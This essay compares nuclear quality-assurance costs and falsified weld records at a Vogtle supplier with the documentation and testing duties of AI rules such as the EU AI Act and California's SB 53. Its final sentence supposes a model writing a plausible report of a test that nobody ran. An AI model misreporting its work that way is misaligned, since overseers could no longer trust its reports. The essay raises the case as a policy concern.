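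With financing, the gap is $1.31 billion. In their model, rework accounts for 47.7% of it, low productivity for 30.1%, extra financing for 18.2% and late supplies for 4.0%. They also divide the overrun by who caused it, attributing 40.6% to design and management teams, 26.1% to construction subcontractors, 22.2% to the regulator and 11.2% to equipment suppliers.

The regulator's share is mostly an assumption. Forsyth and colleagues assumed a skill level for the designers and builders, calculated how much more rework would bring the cost up to the median plant's, and attributed all of that extra rework to the NRC because it often ordered design changes in that era. Such changes fall under the broad complaint about regulation rather than the narrow one about paperwork. The other shares are uncertain too. The builders' share rises from 26% to 38% if they are assumed to be average instead of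 fairly good.

The shortage of qualified suppliers that Hopf describes would be counted under late supplies, which add little cost in the model but cause 36% of the delay. The model assumes only 4% interest, well below the rates of the 1980s, so late parts probably cost real projects more than it estimates. Any quality-assurance cost that the two plants share also drops out of the comparison. The model can therefore be used to explain why some plants cost more than others, but not to estimate what both would have cost under ordinary industrial rules.

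The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 2018 study of nuclear power, which drew on interviews with people from failed and successful projects, also stressed management. The journalist Jeff McMahon reported that David Petti, a senior contributor, put costs at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates and above $8,000 in the West. Western builders tended to start before the design was complete, managed change badly, and had lost suppliers and trained workers during 30 years with almost no construction. However, Eash-Gates and colleagues note that there are few independent checks of Asian cost data.

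Petti was surprised that site preparation and buildings drove the cost, rather than the reactor and turbine. Quality assurance could still be partly responsible. *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023), from the National Academies, puts civil work at 40 to 50% of overnight cost, and that category includes the reactor's own foundations, where nuclear-grade rules apply. The National Academies also agree with MIT about management, finding that a typical US utility lacks the engineers to plan and run a nuclear construction project.

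### Why the causes are hard to separate

When a pipe ran into a beam at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers had to tag and document the clash, an engineer had to evaluate it, and someone had to draw and approve the change before the pipe could be moved. This took days or weeks, and there were thousands of such changes, according to a description of the process quoted by IFP. Meanwhile the crew packed up, started work elsewhere and came back later. An accountant would record the engineer's time as an indirect cost and the crew's as low productivity, and would attribute neither to quality assurance. But the process began with a design error, because the drawing had put the pipe and the beam in the same space.

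Christopher Hartz, who managed procurement quality for the Vogtle contractor Shaw Nuclear Services, gives a smaller example in the Engineering News-Record article *Witness to the Origins of a Huge Nuclear Construction Flop*. If a drawing called for a 12-inch weld and the welder made it 14 inches long, the factory had to file a report, which travelled between offices in Louisiana, Pennsylvania and North Carolina. Getting an answer could take months. Hartz thinks a Westinghouse engineer on the spot could have approved the weld at once. The rule and the way the companies were organised caused the delay together, so dividing it between them by percentage would mean little.

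Quality assurance probably adds more than 13% if we count delays like these. But it seems unlikely to explain most of the rise in costs, because the best-run plants were much cheaper under the same rules.

### Whether certified suppliers make good parts

Jack Devanney, a critic of US nuclear regulation, says that certified suppliers deliver bad parts, which would make certification a poor bargain even at a modest cost. He argues that an N-stamp certifies a supplier's quality programme, not its product, and that the paperwork keeps competitors away, so the few firms with a stamp can charge high prices for poor work.

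Devanney is right about what ASME certifies. ASME's *Certificate of Authorization* (2024), a corporate certificate on Westinghouse's website, attests that ASME verified the adequacy of the company's quality programme and that the company "partially demonstrated" its implementation. But Devanney also says that a stamp doesn't mean anyone has inspected the product, which overlooks the authorised nuclear inspector's role in checking pressure parts.

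Devanney's example is the Shaw Modular Solutions factory in Lake Charles, Louisiana, which made steel sub-modules for Vogtle and V.C. Summer. He says Shaw held three N-stamps, yet the sub-modules were so far out of specification that they did not fit. He claims nobody noticed until they reached Vogtle, because Westinghouse trusted the paperwork and had no inspectors at the factory. The N-stamps may not be very relevant, because the sub-modules were structural steel, not pressure parts, and the factory needed approval as a supplier under Appendix B.

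Quality staff found serious defects at the factory early. The NRC (2010) issued notices of violation and nonconformance to Shaw's nuclear division in April 2010. That June, Hartz sent ten auditors to Lake Charles. They found poor welds, filler metal that nobody could trace, and welders who had put their stamps on other people's welds. The team voted nine to one to stop work, and fabrication did not resume until the last quarter of the year. This is mainly Hartz's own account, though ENR found that letters between Shaw and the NRC confirm serious trouble in 2010.

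Before the audit, Hartz had given the factory conditional approval under what he describes as tremendous pressure. The factory and the company buying from it had the same owner. He says that when he told a senior manager at the factory about the vote, the man threw a letter opener that just missed him. The stop-work order still held for months.

The later history is better evidence for Devanney. In September 2012 the NRC (2012) inspected the factory without notice. Inspectors found that staff were not fixing known problems, including repeated failures to control which welding wire went to which job, but judged that manufacturing generally met the rules. Three months later William Jacobs, who monitored Vogtle for Georgia's utility regulator, testified that some sub-modules had the wrong type of weld and needed repair at the site. He held both Westinghouse and the factory responsible. He also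 said the quality paperwork was missing so many signatures that sorting them out sometimes took longer than making the sub-module.

ENR reported that Vogtle's owners stopped work at Lake Charles in 2013 and that four other suppliers took over some of the modules for the plant's second new reactor. CB&I, which had bought Shaw, decided to inspect and repair all the remaining sub-modules for one large module at the construction site. In December 2013 the factory discovered that one of its welding procedures violated the American Welding Society's code. A year later NRC inspectors came for the fifth time. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Chicago Bridge & Iron Lake Charles* (2015), the company had corrected the welding but had not checked whether the rest of its quality programme worked. The inspectors still found the fabrication itself generally compliant.

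So an inspector could visit the factory, find its programme broadly acceptable and miss bad welds. This is less surprising because the visits covered limited samples, but a buyer who relied on the approval alone would have received defective parts.

### False records, and what good ones are for

Welders who stamp other people's welds create false records, and Lake Charles had a second case of dishonesty. The NRC concluded that workers there had conspired to cheat on a welder qualification test, according to ENR's *Nuke Project Workers Conspired to Cheat Welder Tests*. It imposed no fine, and CB&I agreed to improve its training and quality control. ENR's *CB&I Plant That Feeds Vogtle Project Faces NRC Scrutiny* reports that Shaw's nuclear division had also fired an employee who raised concerns about faulty reinforcing steel.

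False records do more harm than missing ones, because a missing signature prompts someone to look. A company that finds a bad welding procedure can use accurate records to list and examine every weld made with it, but it can't rely on that list if the stamps are false. The auditors in 2010 could object to the filler metal only because the rules required a record of where it came from. This is a good reason to keep records of materials and welds, but a weaker reason to send a report across three states about a weld that is two inches too long.

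Hopf would answer that fabrication defects hardly matter. He writes that no serious nuclear accident has ever resulted from one, and that refineries and bridges hold up well under ordinary industrial standards. But the safety-related parts in US plants have had to meet Appendix B since 1970, and nobody can count the accidents that rejected parts would have caused, so the plants' good record could mean either that the rules work or that they are unnecessary.

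Lake Charles also doesn't settle whether certification secures quality, because a badly run programme is weak evidence against well-run ones. A fair test would compare defect rates for similar parts from nuclear-qualified and ordinary factories, but Raitanen could not get such data for valves.

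## How the nuclear example is applied to AI, and where the comparison holds

Most people who bring nuclear power into arguments about AI claim broadly that regulators crippled a useful technology and could do it again, without mentioning quality assurance. In a 2023 talk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that regulating AI with the ideas used for nuclear power would be fatal to it. He was criticizing the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that developers should show a technology is safe before they use it. "It did not work well for the technology it was invented for," he said, according to Benzinga's *Marc Andreessen Thinks Repeating This Nuclear Power Mistake Will Be Catastrophic*.

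The think tank CNAS (2025) points to Germany, which closed all 17 of its nuclear plants and came to depend more on Russian fossil fuels. It adds that a shortage of nuclear power now holds back AI. CNAS is warning about political backlash, not about quality-assurance paperwork such as weld records.

Supporters of regulation use the same history. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, an entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives their argument that regulation usually prevents bad things, though it also prevents good ones. As evidence, it claims that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since 1975 because the regulator let nobody build a plant until 2023. Both parts of this claim are wrong, since part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 and dozens of US reactors started up after 1975. The NRC authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, but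 utilities had largely stopped ordering them.

Another objection is that the example attributes a complicated history to one cause. For AI to repeat that history literally, changing rules would have to interrupt large training runs and make AI uncompetitive with human workers. Researchers would then have to leave in such numbers that the industry could not recover even after the rules were removed. Nuclear construction depends on trained crews and suppliers in a way that AI probably doesn't. On this view, medicine is a better warning, since rules there slow vaccines and discourage trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

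One reply is that over-regulation may have done much to make nuclear power uncompetitive, even if the industry now needs more than deregulation to recover. That is a fair defence of the historical claim, and rules that changed during construction did raise costs, but it doesn't show that AI would suffer the same way.

### The case for nuclear-level rigour

In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf treats nuclear regulation as a model for AI rather than a warning. She argues that regulators control each component of a nuclear system, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. Her example is a minor software bug that led to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. In her view, developers could already apply nuclear assessment methods to the hardware, software and data in high-risk AI.

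Khlaaf also accuses AI companies of inconsistency. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a federal agency to license powerful models while describing the draft EU AI Act, a much lighter set of rules, as over-regulation. Khlaaf opposes general licensing because AI consists of ordinary hardware and software, so a licence requirement broad enough to cover it could reserve basic tools for a privileged few.

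She describes nuclear practice as slightly stricter than it is, since US quality rules exclude some parts of a plant and let owners apply lighter controls to low-risk equipment. Her argument applies better to components whose failure could spread, and someone would have to identify those components in an AI system.

In a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf discuss a different problem, which is that governments are loosening nuclear regulation partly to supply AI companies with electricity quickly. They argue that licensing exists to make engineers reason about a plant's safety, weigh alternative designs and explain why the plant is safe. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe partly because people spend so much time on licensing and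 learning from failures.

If they are right, removing documents can also remove the thinking that went into them. This seems convincing for a safety analysis, where writing down an argument can expose its gaps, but less so for a form that repeats a serial number.

### The argument about paperwork

The narrow argument about quality-assurance paperwork doesn't seem to have a prominent defender in the AI debate. The engineers who attack nuclear quality rules write about reactors, and the investors who attack AI rules write about regulation in general. Combining their views gives roughly this argument:

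1. Documented quality assurance makes nuclear parts much more expensive.
2. It adds little safety beyond what engineering codes, tests and ordinary factory controls provide.
3. The burden drives suppliers away, and those who remain can charge more.
4. AI rules impose duties of the same kind.
5. These duties will raise the cost of AI in the same way.

Quality assurance raises the price of individual parts far more than the price of a whole plant. Without comparable defect rates, nobody can say how much safety it adds. Suppliers do leave the nuclear market, but partly because there are few orders. The last two steps of the argument depend on what AI rules require and how software costs behave.

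### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to Appendix B in its rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI used to sort job applicants or judge who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

| Nuclear duty | Nearest duty in the AI Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Written quality programme | Quality management system (Article 17) | The AI duty scales with the size of the company |
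| Data package for each order | Technical documentation (Article 11) | One file covers every copy of a system |
| Material, weld and inspection records | Automatic event logs (Article 12) | Software writes the logs while the system runs |
| Supplier audits, ASME survey and outside inspector | Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Developers of most stand-alone systems assess themselves |

Article 17 of the EU AI Act resembles nuclear quality-assurance rules. It requires written procedures for areas including design control, testing, data management, incident reports and record keeping. Developers must keep the technical documentation for ten years.

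The Act also requires developers to test a system against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance, and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It sets no general pass mark, and neither does Appendix B. But a valve maker can look up the acceptable size of a flaw in an engineering code, while AI has few codes that mature.

None of the four AI duties in the table applies yet, so any estimate of their cost is still a forecast. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new EU regulation postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, the year the Act takes full effect according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk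 systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real because they mainly delayed the deadlines.

### Rules and proposals for the most powerful models

Separate rules cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California applies the law to matter for AI governance around the world.

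| Rule or proposal | Procedures and records | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Developers disclose their assessments; no pass mark |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Technical documentation, risk management, incident reports | Developers must evaluate and attack-test models; no pass mark |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Safety documents before training continues | The evidence must support the safety argument |
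| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Common rules for when to stop and check | Developers must show that safeguards work; pass mark undecided |
| Amodei's plan | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | Outside tests; the government could block a model |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

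OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes controls at each stage: isolated environments during research, tests of the model's behaviour before wider use inside the company, and monitoring after release. OpenAI reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. Unlike a written policy on testing, the behaviour tests give results that an outsider could check.

An AI safety case corresponds to the safety analysis in a nuclear licence application, not to the data package that comes with a valve. High prices for nuclear valves are therefore poor evidence against safety cases. Critics who want to use the nuclear example against safety cases would need evidence from licensing, which belongs to the broad argument.

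*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and says it has begun to follow these principles voluntarily. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The wait is not itself paperwork or a test, and it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one unless evaluators use the time to find out which it is.

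David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He prefers product liability to government approval, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability needs no paperwork in advance, though a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to keep records. Liability also works poorly for a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

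### What the duties cost

For AI, a year's compliance cost is roughly

*F + R × c + D × v*

where *F* is the fixed cost for a developer or model, *R* the number of releases that need a new assessment, *c* the cost of each assessment, *D* the days of delay and *v* the cost of one day. The number of copies does not appear. A valve maker traces the steel and examines the welds of every valve, but an AI developer can document a model once and serve a million users with it.

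The main published estimate for the yearly cost of the high-risk requirements is €29,277 per system, from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. Documents and record keeping account for only €4,390, or 15%. The largest item is accuracy and robustness, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, then about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

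More recent figures don't add much. Song (2026), in the Korean outlet Wikitree, gives about €29,300 per system a year, which looks like the 2021 estimate rounded up. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems and attributes it to the Commission.

The percentages below are markups on what each system costs to develop.

| Compliance cost | €1 million product | €1 billion model |
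|---|---|---|
| €29,277 (2021 study, one year) | 2.9% | 0.003% |
| €40,400 (top of the Commission's range) | 4.0% | 0.004% |
| €222,277 (one year plus the cheapest new quality system) | 22% | 0.02% |
| €359,277 (one year plus the dearest new quality system) | 36% | 0.04% |

The compliance burden for the €1 million product depends mostly on whether the company already has a quality management system. A medical-device maker probably does, but a start-up with one product may not, and could face a larger markup than a nuclear plant does. Compliance also costs €29,277 a year, which over five years comes to about 15% of the original development cost, although the product should be earning money by then.

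The €1 billion column is less realistic, because the 2021 study was based on an AI system costing about €170,000, and nobody could assess a frontier model properly for €40,400. But even if the work cost a hundred times as much, the markup would be 0.4%.

Running the safeguards costs far more than documenting them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety controls add 20% to its computing overhead during development. If computing made up half the cost of a €1 billion model and the controls raised computing costs by 20%, they would add €100 million. That 10% markup is close to the nuclear plant's 13%. However, it pays for monitoring while the model trains, and OpenAI adopted these controls itself.

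Delay can also cost more than paperwork. If a rule delayed the release of the €1 billion model by 60 to 90 days, financing alone would cost €16 million to €25 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. That is at least 400 times the top of the Commission's range, and lost sales could cost much more. Amodei's wait should cost less, because the company could sell the new model in the meantime.

Much also depends on whether competitors hold back too. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, and that common rules would reduce this problem.

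### Where AI could come to resemble nuclear power

Frequent updates could create the same kind of repeated work for AI developers that makes nuclear parts expensive. Under the AI Act, a developer must assess a high-risk system again after a "substantial modification". Suppose the €1 million product changes every month and each new assessment costs €10,000 (an invented figure). If every update counts as substantial, the developer pays €120,000 a year, about four times the 2021 estimate for everything else. If only one update counts, the developer pays €10,000. The definition of a substantial change could therefore affect costs more than the length of the forms does. The Act already exempts some changes to systems that keep learning, if the developer planned and documented them in the first assessment.

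Each customer also has to repeat some of the compliance work. An employer or bank that uses a high-risk system must arrange human oversight and keep logs, however many others have bought the same system. This work resembles a nuclear plant's inspection of incoming parts, and its cost won't appear in the developer's accounts.

Qualified assessors are scarce too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations in its pilot. Their staff work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and on what they may publish. If every frontier developer needed such a team before each release, companies would have to wait for the same few specialists. Nuclear builders have the same problem finding qualified suppliers. Admitting more assessors would shorten the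 wait, but approval from an unqualified assessor would provide little assurance.

High fixed costs favour large companies, as Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen's firm, argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, partly because he thinks development rules would entrench the biggest companies. His concern applies more to the AI Act's high-risk rules, although the Act offers small companies some simpler procedures, than to SB 53, whose main duties fall on frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

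Large AI developers can also avoid the duplicate quality programmes that burden nuclear suppliers who sell abroad. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers California's law and EU obligations in one document, and draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

### Whether AI can do the paperwork

AI might make much of this cheaper, including the nuclear paperwork. Rumsey (2025), writing for a US national laboratory, calls paperwork one of the things AI does best and describes a project to use AI for reactor licensing. In TBPN Digest's *David Ulevitch on American Dynamism* (2025), the investor David Ulevitch says that checking a reactor design change against NRC rules can take three months and $10 million in consultants' fees, and that a language model could find every affected rule in minutes. An engineer would still have to work out whether the changed reactor meets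 those rules.

The same limit applies to AI developers. If AI wrote all the documents and records in the 2021 estimate at no cost, the yearly cost would fall by 15%, from €29,277 to €24,887. Automation could save more by running tests or helping people monitor a system. It would not shorten a mandatory wait. Outside assessors might also have more to read if documents cost almost nothing to produce.

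Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that AI-generated licensing documents can serve their purpose, since the engineers would skip the reasoning. That objection is weaker for routine records, because software that logs a training run as it happens is probably more reliable than an employee who reconstructs the run afterwards. But if a model writes a plausible report of a test that nobody ran, the company has the same problem as a factory where welders stamp each other's work.
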